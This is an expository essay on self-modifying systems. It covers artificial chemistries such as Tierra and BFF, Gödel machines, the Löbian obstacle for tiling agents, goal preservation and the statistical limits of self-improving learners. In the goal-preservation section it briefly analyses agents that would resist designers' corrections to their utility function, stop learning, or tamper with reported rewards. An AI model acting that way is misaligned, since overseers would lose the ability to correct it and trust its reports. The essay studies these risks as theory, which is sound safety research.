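Fontana and Buss had also described larger organisations made of two self-maintaining collections, joined by extra functions that reactions between the two produce. Mathis and colleagues combined 455 pairs and found that both collections persisted in only about 5% of cases. One dominated in about 27%, and in the other 68% hardly anything was left of either. Collections counted as persisting if they overlapped with the originals by more than a tenth on average, so even the 5% may include some that were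 heavily altered.

### Tierra

Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, begins with a program that can already copy itself. Ray wrote this ancestor, which is 80 instructions long, in a language of 32 instructions for a simulated computer. The program finds its own beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, calculates its length, requests a free block of memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time and starts the copy running as a separate program.

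The operating system gives each program processor time in turn. A program may read and run any code in memory, but it may write only in its own block and in the block where it is building its offspring. When memory is nearly full, a routine called the Reaper removes programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and programs that make errors move up faster. Ray also flipped bits at random and made copying slightly unreliable, so that variants would appear.

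Tierra's programs can't overwrite their neighbours, but they can exploit them. A single mutation can turn a marker in the middle of the ancestor into a second end marker. The program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces offspring without the code for copying. These offspring can't reproduce alone, but when they search nearby memory for the marker of the copying code, they find a neighbour's marker and run the neighbour's code. Ray called these programs parasites. Hosts that parasites couldn't exploit appeared later, as did hyperparasites, which captured the processor time of parasites that tried to use their code.

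Whether a program can reproduce therefore depends on its neighbours as well as on its own instructions. *Creativity in Evolution* lists Ray among those who stress the importance of this mutual dependence for open-ended evolution. The dependence also limits the parasites, since parasites that displaced all their hosts could no longer reproduce. Nobody wrote that limit into Tierra, but Ray did impose the limit on the total number of programs. Without the Reaper, memory would fill up and no program could obtain a block for its offspring.

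### Self-replicators from random bytes

A more recent system called BFF starts with random strings of 64 bytes instead of an ancestor. It repeatedly picks two strings, joins them, runs the 128 bytes as a single program and separates them again. The programs use a dialect of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. Instructions in this dialect read and write the same bytes that contain them, so a program can rewrite its partner and itself while it runs. After enough interactions, strings that copy themselves usually appear and take over the population.

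*Computational Life* (2024), which reported these takeovers, also describes a similar experiment on a grid with programs in another language, Forth. One self-replicator quickly filled the grid. Programs kept replicating after that, but different variants appeared and continued to compete, and no particular one lasted.

*Computational Life* argued that interaction between programs is an effective way to find self-replicators. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, tested this with a detector that can recognise a self-replicator before it spreads. The detector runs a program through five rounds of copying alongside random partners, and counts it as a self-replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reliably come through. They compared interaction with simply generating strings at random:

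| How the strings arise | Average number tested before the first self-replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in BFF | 5,000,000 |
| Random, with all bytes equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random, with bytes in the proportions that BFF writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random, with half the bytes instructions on average | 450,000 |
| The same, but with byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

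Byte 64 helps because it can place the reading and writing positions exactly one string apart, so that copying begins in the right place.

Generating whole new strings changes far more bytes than a typical interaction does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried changing each byte with a probability of only 1 in 200. With the best mix of bytes, it took about 1.9 million strings to find a self-replicator, still fewer than with interaction. But they had used their knowledge of the language to choose that mix, and with all bytes equally likely, the same mutation rate took 950 million. Interaction is therefore not an unusually powerful way to find self-replicators, but they need it to spread, because mutation alone changes each string independently.

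In such a population, the patterns that persist are those that copy themselves, useful or not. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) adds mathematical tasks and lets programs that solve them interact more often, but the experimenters never copy a program themselves. Over a million rounds, self-replication and problem-solving consistently emerged together. A program that solved its task but couldn't replicate still lost its place to one that could. The useful behaviour also depended on the experimenters checking the answers, which gave successful programs their advantage.

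### What the experimenters kept fixed

| | AlChemy | Tierra | BFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Lambda calculus | 32 instructions | Dialect of Brainfuck |
| Memory | At most 1,000 characters per function | One area shared by all programs | 64 bytes per string |
| Population limit | 1,000 functions | As many programs as fit in memory | A constant number of strings |
| Removal rule | One at random for each new function | The Reaper's queue | None, since programs overwrite one another |
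| Running time | At most 10,000 steps per reaction | A share of processor time per turn | A maximum number of steps per run |
| What emerged | Collections that regenerate their members | Parasites that depend on hosts | Self-replicators that spread and vary |

The limits on memory and population would keep all three systems bounded in size even if nothing of interest emerged. Any system with a bounded state space has this trivial guarantee, however freely it transforms itself.

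AlChemy's removal rule keeps the total number of functions at 1,000, and a constant total can easily be mistaken for a sign of organisation. *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology* (Bich and Arnellos, 2012) quotes the biologist Paul Weiss, who proposed that a collection is a system if the whole varies much less than the sum of the variances of its parts. Measured by its number of functions, the population would pass this test even if every reaction produced a random result, because the number of each kind would fluctuate while the total stayed the same. Evidence of emergent organisation has to come from something the limits do not fix, such as which functions are present.

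Without the removal rule, AlChemy's population would grow by one function with every productive reaction, but the two laws for P(i, j) would still hold because they depend on the language. The patterns emerged in a language that Fontana and Buss had adjusted to make them possible, by allowing a function to act on another only if it begins with λ. They explain that without this restriction, the population would fill up with expressions that only one particular collision can produce, and no network of reactions could form.

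Part of the language can evolve too. In *Semantic closure demonstrated by the evolution of a universal constructor architecture*, Clark, Hickinbotham and Stepney (2017) built an artificial chemistry in which a machine reads a genome and constructs what it describes. The genome also describes the reading machine, so a mutation can change what the rest of the genome means. These meanings evolved in their experiments, but the lower-level language that runs the reading machine stayed fixed.

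### Kampis's component systems

In *Self-Modifying Systems in Biology and Cognitive Science* (1991), the Hungarian systems theorist George Kampis argued that some systems have no fixed state space. Cliff Joslyn explains and criticises the argument in a review of the book. Kampis distinguishes mechanisms, whose possible states we can specify in advance, from *component systems*, which build new kinds of part out of existing ones. Chemical reaction networks, genetics and natural languages are examples of component systems. Each new kind of part gives the system new properties, so its state space grows. Kampis claims that we can't predict how it will grow, however much of the system's history we know.

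The obvious reply is a version of Ashby's larger-machine argument, which starts with a space that already contains everything the system could build, such as all possible genomes.

Kampis objects that describing a component takes about as much information as producing it, and that the amount grows exponentially with the number and size of the components. A model based on such descriptions would save no effort, because we could find out what the system produces only by letting it run. He also argues that any list of possible properties must be incomplete, since every combination of parts has unforeseen side effects.

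Joslyn agrees with the conclusion but thinks the argument should be clearer. In his view, Kampis should have conceded that a complete model is possible in principle, and then shown that nobody could build or use one. We can imagine a computer the size of the solar system that takes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years to calculate the answer, but this gives us no understanding of the system. Joslyn also thinks Kampis is less clear about how scientists should proceed once they accept these limits.

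The argument from complexity shows only that the modeller lacks a usable state space. A single string in BFF has 256⁶⁴ possible values, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Nobody can list them, but a population with a fixed number of such strings still has a fixed state space, which it never leaves. In AlChemy, the limits on population and length also make the space finite. A few lines of grammar define every possible lambda expression, although they do not determine which ones will appear, so Joslyn's conclusion that the state spaces of complex systems "cannot be formally defined, only discovered" is too strong for these populations.

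The argument from unforeseen properties is harder to dismiss. One of Fontana and Buss's functions copied both itself and the only other function present. If it had acted on a certain function from another run, it would have turned that function into something different. Someone who saw only the original pair might have listed "copies whatever it acts on" among the function's properties. But the lambda calculus already determined the result of the other interaction. Kampis needs cases in which nothing determines the result in advance, and an observer's surprise is not evidence of one. These experiments can't settle whether real chemistry contains such cases, because their languages determine every result.

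A guarantee of bounded behaviour may be possible even without a usable list. We could prove that the P(i, j) family is closed because all its members shared a single property, but we had to know which property to check. For a system that creates new parts, a property chosen in advance may miss the ways those parts can do harm.

Abramsky and colleagues take a position close to Kampis's. They argue that living systems, unlike physical ones, can change the rules that govern them, and that this is hard to describe with conventional mathematics. But they attribute this difficulty partly to missing tools and call for, among other things, algorithms that can change the rules by which their rules change. Such algorithms could describe deeper self-modification, but they would still run in some language that stays fixed throughout.

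### Constant organisation and changing structure

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced *autopoiesis*, or self-production, in the early 1970s. A living cell continually makes its own components. Its *organisation* is the set of relations that make it a living cell, and its *structure* is the particular components and relations it has at a given time. The cell can replace its molecules while its organisation stays the same.

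In AlChemy, the functions present at any moment correspond to the structure, and the laws that relate them correspond to the organisation. Bich and Arnellos contrast this way of thinking with Ashby's. Ashby describes fixed components that change state, as the homeostat's magnets do, whereas Maturana and Varela describe components that come into existence and disappear. On their account, the whole network of processes, rather than a central controller, maintains the organisation, so the organisation can stay constant without a protected part.

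Bich and Arnellos also deny that organisation and structure are sharply separate, and argue that autopoiesis is possible only where processes transform things as molecular processes do. They connect autopoiesis with an intrinsic instability. AlChemy's functions lack this instability because they never decay by themselves and disappear only when the simulation removes them. The comparison with AlChemy therefore shows how relations can outlast components, but not that AlChemy is alive.

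The claim that organisation stays constant is partly true by definition. A cell that loses its organisation is no longer a living cell, so every cell keeps its organisation for as long as it lives. The definition doesn't tell us how long a cell will live. To predict that, we would need to know which losses the network can repair. Mathis and colleagues tried to find this out in AlChemy by exchanging functions.

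The states in which an organisation persists may also differ from those that someone else finds acceptable. A cancer cell, for example, keeps the organisation of a living cell while it multiplies beyond the limits the body needs.

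## Agents that rewrite themselves only after a proof

In populations such as AlChemy and BFF, programs change before it is clear which changes will persist. A self-modifying system could instead make only those changes that it has first proved to be improvements. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes such a program, which can rewrite all of its own code. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formula of arithmetic can refer to itself.

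### How the Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine is a computer that receives inputs, including rewards, from an environment and sends outputs back. Its initial program has two parts. One interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm. The other, the *proof searcher*, looks for a proof that some change to the program would be worth making.

The searcher derives its proofs from axioms stored in the program. Some describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what the designer knows about the environment, and which inputs and actions raise or lower the total reward. For example, one axiom might be that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. Others cover arithmetic, probability theory and the initial contents of the memory, including the program itself. The rest define the utility function u, which in the standard case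 is the expected total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime.

A program can contain a complete description of itself. Some programs, for example, print their own source code. Kleene's second recursion theorem generalises this. For any computable procedure that takes a program as input, there is a program that gives the same result as the procedure applied to that program's own code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use the theorem to construct programs that simulate their own code to decide how to change it. They claim that these programs are equivalent to the Gödel machine, in a sense they call rewrite-equivalence, and share its optimality guarantee.

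The Gödel machine changes itself in four steps:

1. The searcher runs many short programs, each of which tries to build a proof. They can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record what the memory currently contains, so no invalid step can enter a proof.
2. One of these programs also writes a candidate for the new code, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*.
3. An instruction tests whether the last line of the proof is a *target theorem*. This is a statement of the form u(switch at time t) > u(keep the present program at time t).
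4. If it is, and there is still enough time before t, the machine waits until t and hands control to switchprog, which may rewrite any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

In Schmidhuber's example, the machine starts out running AIXI(t,l), a general learning method by Marcus Hutter that has a very long set-up phase. If the machine would get the most reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, then with suitable axioms there is a short proof that interrupting the set-up to start pressing brings more reward. The machine can switch once it has found that proof.

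Even a short proof can take a long time to find. The initial searcher gives each proof-building program w a share P(w) of the running time, which falls exponentially with the program's length. If w needs f steps to produce the proof, the search takes at most a small multiple of f/P(w) steps. In a language with 32 instructions, a program ten instructions long gets a share of 32⁻¹⁰, or about one part in 10¹⁵. If it needs a thousand steps, the search may take around 10¹⁸ steps, which is more than thirty years at a billion steps a second. The machine can rewrite the searcher to make it faster, but only after the slow searcher has found a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues note that practical systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine test their changes instead of proving them worthwhile.

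### What carries over to the new code

The new code need not contain the old axioms, the old utility function or a proof searcher. In *2006* (2007), a survey of the history and prospects of AI, Schmidhuber notes that even removing the proof searcher can be optimal, for instance when the best thing the machine can do is press a lever forever and searching for proofs would only waste time.

The standard by which the machine judged the first rewrite carries over to later ones, even if the new code no longer contains it. A target theorem compares the consequences of switching with those of not switching, including all later rewrites, with both measured by the utility function in force when the machine decides. If the new code contains a different utility function, the machine has proved that a successor with that function would do better by the old one.

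Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that u can be written formally and that the axioms are consistent. Under these assumptions, if the machine has proved a target theorem for some switchprog, running that switchprog has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The target theorem compares switching now with continuing the search, which includes every alternative the search would later find. If one of them made waiting worthwhile, switching now would not have the higher utility, and the target theorem would be false.

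Schmidhuber calls such a change "globally optimal", but he compares it only with what the present program would do if it kept running. A far better program may exist that the searcher would never find, or whose advantage does not follow from the axioms. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove. In some environments it never proves a target theorem, so it never changes.

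The assumption of consistency is also too weak for the theorem's conclusion. Consistent axioms never lead to a contradiction, but they can be false. Suppose one axiom is the false claim that pressing the lever produces a reward. The machine could then validly prove that it should delete everything except the code for pressing the lever. The guarantee requires *soundness*, meaning that the statements the machine proves are true.

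The Gödel machine also has protected parts, all of them outside the code it rewrites. The hardware executes instructions by the same rules throughout, and no program can overwrite the clock or the stored inputs. If new code could write its own rewards into the input bits, the axioms about where rewards come from would be false.

### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty for agents that reason about their own future proofs. They studied *tiling* agents, which approve successors built on the same pattern as themselves, like identical tiles repeated across a floor. They required that an agent be able to approve a successor without predicting its every action. A capable successor has to make new decisions as situations arise, so its predecessor can rely only on general facts about how it decides.

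Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe, meaning that it keeps the state inside the acceptable set B. The agent is considering a successor that will follow the same rule with the same system T. It doesn't know which action b the successor will choose, but it knows that the successor will choose b only if T proves that b is safe. To conclude that b will be safe, it has to prove the following for every possible b:

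if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

This looks harmless to anyone who already relies on T. If □P stands for "T proves P", the statement has the form □P → P. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that T can prove such a statement only if it can already prove P:

if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". The theorem applies to any system whose axioms a program can list and that contains enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs.

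One proof of Löb's theorem uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add "not P" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system then proves that T does not prove P. This is equivalent to proving that the enlarged system is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem the enlarged system must be inconsistent. Therefore "not P" contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

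So the agent can establish the missing step only for actions it could already prove safe by itself. To approve the successor in general, it needs the step for every action, and T would then prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. *Tiling Agents*, a reference page, calls an agent's inability to form this kind of trust the *Löbian obstacle*.

The agent can still check a particular proof line by line, such as the successor's proof that b is safe. Requiring the successor to submit every proof would avoid the obstacle, but the original agent would have to check proofs permanently and so would be a protected part.

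The obstacle may limit which proofs exist, but it is consistent with Schmidhuber's theorem, which covers only changes for which the machine has found a proof. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that making part of the proof searcher twice as fast is beneficial. But much of a faster searcher's value comes from the rewrites it will find. To prove that it is worth having, the machine seems to need to assume that rewrites it proves useful really are useful, an assumption of the form □P → P. Speeding up the part that deals with the environment does not raise this difficulty.

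### A chain of weaker systems

An agent can avoid the obstacle for a while if each successor uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus an axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every statement P. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂.

An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, because the axioms of T₃ include the statement that whatever T₂ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ can't approve a successor that also uses T₀, so the chain ends after three rewrites.

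A chain that starts at T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ allows a million rewrites, but a machine that rewrites itself once a second will use them up in about eleven and a half days and then have to stop changing. Behaviour stays bounded along the chain, but each successor can prove less than its predecessor. For instance, the agent with T₃ can prove that T₂ is consistent, but the agent with T₂ can't.

### A way round the obstacle

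One proposed way round, called *parametric polymorphism*, lets every agent in the chain use the same system. In a simple version, the system contains a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number, zero or larger. In place of □P → P, it has the following axiom for each statement P(κ):

if □P(κ) and κ > 0, then P(κ − 1)

Suppose an agent acts only after proving that its action will keep the state in B for at least κ steps. It is considering a successor that will take over one step later and follow the same rule. If κ is 0, the agent has nothing to prove. Otherwise, the successor will act only after proving the same about its own action. By the axiom, the state will then actually stay in B for at least κ − 1 steps. If the agent can also show that the state is in B during the step before the successor takes over, that makes the κ steps its rule requires. So it can approve the successor,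 which can approve its own successor in the same way, and so on indefinitely.

These axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. They are trivially true when κ is 0, and if they are true when κ is n, then everything the system proves is true when κ is n, which makes the axioms true when κ is n + 1. The state therefore stays in B for any number of steps, but only someone reasoning outside the system can conclude this. Each agent can prove only that the state stays in B for κ steps, and it doesn't know how large κ is.

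The method also doesn't work for some other goals. Suppose the goal is that one of the agents eventually presses a button. This goal doesn't mention κ, so the agent can conclude from the successor's proof only that someone will press the button if κ is greater than 0. Since κ might be 0, the agent can't approve the successor. This restriction is useful because without it, each agent could leave the button to the next, and nobody would ever press it. Staying within limits is an easier goal for this method because a guarantee over κ steps splits into guarantees over single steps.

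### Tiling without proofs

Agents that reason with probabilities do not need to prove that their successors are safe. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) begin with Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They study agents that maximise expected utility, and say that a set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them.

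Some standard ways of making decisions do not tile. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, Omega, a perfect predictor of people, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays $100, but only to someone who would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay on heads gains $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, and an agent that takes the result into account will refuse. If that agent knows about the toss in advance, it has a reason to rewrite itself into one that pays.

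*Updateless decision theory*, introduced by Wei Dai, avoids this conflict by choosing the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew how the coin would land. In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy, with an action for every possible observation, in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues assume a fair world, where outcomes depend on what the agent does and not on how it decides. Every policy that includes self-modification then has an equivalent without it that behaves the same from the outside and has the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles all its future actions at once never has to rely on a later version of itself.

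In another version, the agent chooses one action at a time and may fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose it must choose a red or a green button twice. We erase its memory of the first choice before the second, but tell it which choice it is making. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing if the two choices differ. If it thinks the chance that its other choice is green is less than one third, it will choose red, even though choosing green twice would be better. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself into one that chooses a complete policy.

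Demski and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent faces no such coordination problems, and then prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself. They admit that the assumption is too strong, because it comes close to assuming that the agent already regards its own decisions as good. They offer these results as sketches and propose replacing the assumption with more detailed ones. Probabilistic reasoning removes the Löbian obstacle, but the agent still needs a reason to expect its successor to decide well.

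### Keeping the same goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent that could change its goal would keep it. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function or policy it will use at the next step. It can choose almost any utility function or policy. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and utility one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. The total is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9.

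Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent values each future step by the utility function it will have at that time.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will go on following its present policy, whatever modifications it makes.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and predicts its future actions from the policy it will actually have.

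The realistic agent maximises the expected value of u + γV(π′), where u is its present utility function, π′ is the policy it is about to adopt, and V(π′) is the value, measured by u, of following π′ from the next step on. The ignorant agent uses its present policy π instead of π′, and the hedonistic agent uses its future utility functions instead of u.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and wins. Because of a bug, it can also submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the agent earns an average of 0.5 a step when it tries to win but only 0.1 when it no longer cares. Each agent then values its options as follows:

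| Agent | Keep the utility function | Replace it with a constant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse the change. The hedonistic agent makes it because its future self will be perfectly satisfied. The ignorant agent doesn't foresee that it will then stop trying to win, so it is indifferent and could make the change by accident.

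Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. For the realistic agent, they show by induction that if it starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. If an agent with an optimal policy adopted one that acts worse after some observation, its expected utility would fall, because it gives every observation a positive probability. Adopting that policy would therefore not have been optimal. The theorem covers only situations that the agent's actual choices can lead to, so a later policy may contain bad instructions for situations that never arise.

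No component protects the realistic agent's utility function. The agent could replace it at any step, but a harmful replacement always scores lower under the current function. The agent can still make changes that do not lower the score, such as speeding up its code. The Gödel machine evaluates rewrites in the same way, because its target theorem uses the current utility function and its axioms describe how the new code will behave.

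The theorem assumes that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about the environment depend on its modifications. This plays a similar role to the fairness assumption of Demski and colleagues. The theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its inputs. The chess player may still alter the chess program to always report a win if its utility depends on reported wins.

Preserving a utility function is desirable only if the function was right. If the designers made a mistake and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they intend the utility function to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent may rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove any exploration they built in, if exploring lowers its expected utility.

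### When the agent's judgement is slightly wrong

The agents that Everitt and colleagues describe choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents that do not. Their main result concerns an *ε-optimiser*, an agent whose initial choice, including all its later consequences, falls short of the best possible by at most ε. After self-modification, the average loss of future utility at step t can be as large as

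ε/γ^(t−1), or 1/(1 − γ) if that is smaller

This follows from the discounting. A loss of δ from step t onwards counts as only γ^(t−1)δ when the agent evaluates it at step 1. Since the initial policy may lose at most ε by that measure, δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). No agent can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), because that is all the utility there is. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit grows as follows:

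| Step | Limit on the average loss of future utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 21 | 0.08 |
| 41 | 0.68 |
| 61 | 5.6 |
| 67 and later | 10, which is all of it |

For example, an agent could press the right button for 66 steps and then switch to a policy that presses the wrong one forever. At the start, all of that later loss counts as slightly less than 0.01, so the plan is within the permitted error.

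In particular cases, the collapse can come much sooner, because the limit applies to an average over everything that might happen. Suppose the agent has a one in a thousand chance of making a rare observation at the first step, and plans to act as badly as possible from then on if it does. If it makes the observation, it loses 9 units of utility as counted from the start, but the average loss is only 0.009.

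Tětek and colleagues find that other imperfections do not compound in this way. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however often it modifies itself. With the same numbers, this limit is 0.2. The agent applies its slightly wrong standard perfectly, so it never adopts a successor that is worse by that standard. Agents with slightly wrong beliefs or too strong a preference for early rewards also lose no more than they would if they couldn't modify themselves.

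These results are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues assume that no human steps in to correct the agent. The deterioration matters if the agent's designers used discounting only to make the calculations manageable and care about the distant steps as much as the early ones. If they really care as little about later steps as the discounting implies, they lose at most ε.

The model requires only the initial policy to be within ε of the optimum. If every later version were too, the loss would never exceed ε at any step. When ε = 0, the requirement carries over from each version to the next, which gives the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. A property can therefore survive unlimited rewriting without any protected code, provided that each version judges its successor soundly. But one false judgement may be enough to lose the property, because the new code may no longer check later changes.

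## Learners that enlarge what they can represent

An agent that learns from examples usually can't prove that a change will improve its behaviour. It can only measure how well the changed version does on the examples it has, which are a small sample of the situations it will meet. If the agent can also rewrite itself to represent more complicated patterns, it can more easily fit the sample by chance. Learning theory gives an exact condition under which results on a finite sample still reliably predict results in new situations.

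### Reliable learning and capacity

Suppose a learner has to label examples yes or no. A *predictor* is a function that gives every possible example a label. Each example and its correct label come as a pair, drawn independently of the other pairs from a fixed probability distribution that the learner doesn't know. The *risk* R(h) of a predictor h is the probability that it mislabels a new example. The learner can't observe the risk, so it picks a predictor from some family by measuring errors on a sample of labelled examples.

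The family is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learnable if, for any accuracy ε and failure probability δ, some number of examples is enough for the learner to find a predictor whose risk is within ε of the best in the family, with probability at least 1 − δ. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Nonuniform Learnability*, point out that this number may depend on ε and δ, but not on the labelling rule or the distribution. An engineer can therefore work out how many examples to collect before seeing any.

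The *capacity* of a family of predictors, or its VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each predictor in a family labels numbers above its own threshold "yes" and all others "no". The family can label any single number either way, but no predictor in it can label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no", so the family's capacity is 1.

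For yes-or-no labels, a family is learnable exactly when its capacity is finite, a result that Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Learnability Beyond Uniform Convergence*, calls the fundamental theorem of learning theory. If the capacity is K, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the error measured on m examples is close to the true risk for every predictor in the family at once. The largest difference is about

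√((K + ln(1/δ))/m)

multiplied by a constant. The predictor with the lowest measured error therefore has a risk at most twice this difference above the best.

If the capacity is infinite, no sample size m is enough. For any m, there are 2m examples that the family can label in every way. If these examples are equally likely and a coin toss fixes each label, the learner sees at most half of them and can only guess the rest. Its average risk is therefore at least 1/4, even though the family contains a predictor that gets all of them right.

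### The family that the agent could reach

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, apply this theory to agents that modify themselves. Like a Gödel machine, their agent changes itself only after proving that the change raises its utility. But the proof concerns only the immediate increase, and the utility may simply be how well the agent fits the examples it has. They distinguish five kinds of self-modification:

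| Kind | What the agent changes | Effect on learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | The family of predictors, for example by adding features | Can raise capacity |
| Architectural | Wiring, depth or memory layout | Can raise capacity, because a new architecture expresses a new family |
| Algorithmic | How it picks a predictor from the family | Cannot make up for infinite capacity |
| Substrate | The machine it runs on | None between general-purpose computers, but a loss of memory can be fatal |
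| Metacognitive | How it proposes, schedules and accepts changes | Determines which families it can reach |

The threshold predictors show why memory matters. A machine with N memory states must end its training in one of them, so it can produce at most N predictors. These are too few to approximate every possible threshold closely, even though the family's capacity is only 1.

The *policy-reachable family* is the union of all the predictor families that the agent could reach, given its starting point, utility and rule for accepting changes. The theorem states that self-modification preserves learnability if and only if this family has finite capacity.

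If the reachable family has finite capacity, the measured error is close to the true risk for all reachable predictors at once. The agent also uses the sample to decide which family to move to. This does not make the sample misleading, as it otherwise could, because the estimate already covers every family the agent might have chosen. If the capacity is infinite, the coin-tossing argument applies to the reachable family, and no sample size is enough for every distribution.

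The result applies the classical theorem to a new family, so its main contribution is identifying the right family. The sample has to be large enough for everything the agent could become, even if the agent never changes. The theorem about unrestricted switching likewise covers every transformation that could ever be on the system's list.

Limiting the capacity of each family separately is not enough. Suppose an agent always has just one predictor, which labels the numbers on some finite list "yes" and all others "no". Its current family has a capacity of 0, because a single predictor can label each number in only one way. But if the agent can replace the list with any other finite list, the reachable predictors together can label any finite set of numbers in every way, so their combined capacity is infinite. Every one of these changes would pass a check on the capacity of each new family.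 An earlier version of the paper stated the theorem in terms of the separate families, and the revised version corrects this by using their union.

### An agent that keeps raising the degree

An agent can lose the guarantee through changes that all look beneficial. One example uses predictors that output "yes" wherever a polynomial of degree *k* is positive. Their capacity is *k* + 1, because such a polynomial can take any chosen signs at *k* + 1 points but can change sign at most *k* times.

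Suppose the right answer is yes for positive numbers and no for negative ones, but 10% of labels are wrong at random. A polynomial of degree 1 can reach a risk of 0.10, which is the lowest possible. On a sample of 100 examples, it will disagree with about ten labels. An agent that keeps raising the degree can never do worse on the sample, because a higher degree limit still allows every lower-degree polynomial. The error on the sample falls in steps as the polynomial bends to fit the wrong labels, and it reaches zero at about degree 18.

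Meanwhile the risk has gone up. If the polynomial changes sign about midway between neighbouring examples, its answer for a new number matches the label of the nearest example. That answer is counted as wrong if exactly one of the two labels, the new number's or the nearest example's, is wrong, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. More data of the same kind won't help this agent. A thousand examples would raise the polynomial's degree to about 180 and leave the risk around 0.18.

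Wang and colleagues prove that if an agent can always raise its capacity while still fitting its data, a utility that rewards fit and gives even a slight bonus for capacity can drive capacity up without limit. Each increase in degree raises the utility, even after the fit is perfect. The bonus simplifies the proof, but capacity can also grow without limit in an agent that has no bonus and keeps receiving noisy examples.

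### The Two-Gate rule

To prevent this, Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two conditions, which they call *Two-Gate*. It uses a validation set, a second sample that the agent does not train on. The agent may adopt a new predictor only if

1. its error on the validation set is lower than the old predictor's by at least 2ε + τ, and
2. its family lies inside a reference family chosen in advance, whose capacity is at most K.

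Here ε is the largest likely gap between validation error and true risk for any predictor in the reference family, and τ is the minimum improvement the designer requires. Suppose ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, and a change lowers the validation error from 0.30 to 0.25. In the worst case, true risk fell from 0.28 to 0.27, which is still an improvement of 0.01. By the same reasoning, every accepted change lowers true risk by at least τ, unless the validation set was unusually unrepresentative.

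The cap lets an agent reuse the same validation set for any number of changes, provided that nobody uses that set to choose the reference family, K, ε or τ. Without the cap, the agent could try ever more complicated predictors until one happened to fit the validation set too, and ε would be meaningless. The validation set must be large, though. With K = 31, a 5% chance of failure and the constant in the formula taken as 1, an ε of 0.02 requires about 85,000 examples.

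Because each accepted change lowers the risk by at least τ, the number of accepted changes is at most

(R(h₀) − R*)/τ

where h₀ is the starting predictor and R* is the lowest risk in the reference family. If the risk starts at 0.30 and can fall to 0.10 at best, a margin of 0.01 allows at most 20 changes. The actual limit can be much lower, because each change also has to reduce the validation error by 2ε + τ. With ε = 0.02, the validation error starts at 0.32 or less and can't fall below 0.08, so there is room for only four reductions of 0.05.

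Improvement under this guarantee therefore has to end. Wang and colleagues suggest letting K grow with the amount of data, for example in proportion to √m, so that the agent can represent more as it learns more. The revised paper treats this as a separate guarantee for each sample size. Even then, risk can't be negative, so an agent whose risk starts at 0.30 can make at most 30 changes that each lower it by 0.01. Smaller margins allow more changes, but the total improvement can't exceed 0.30.

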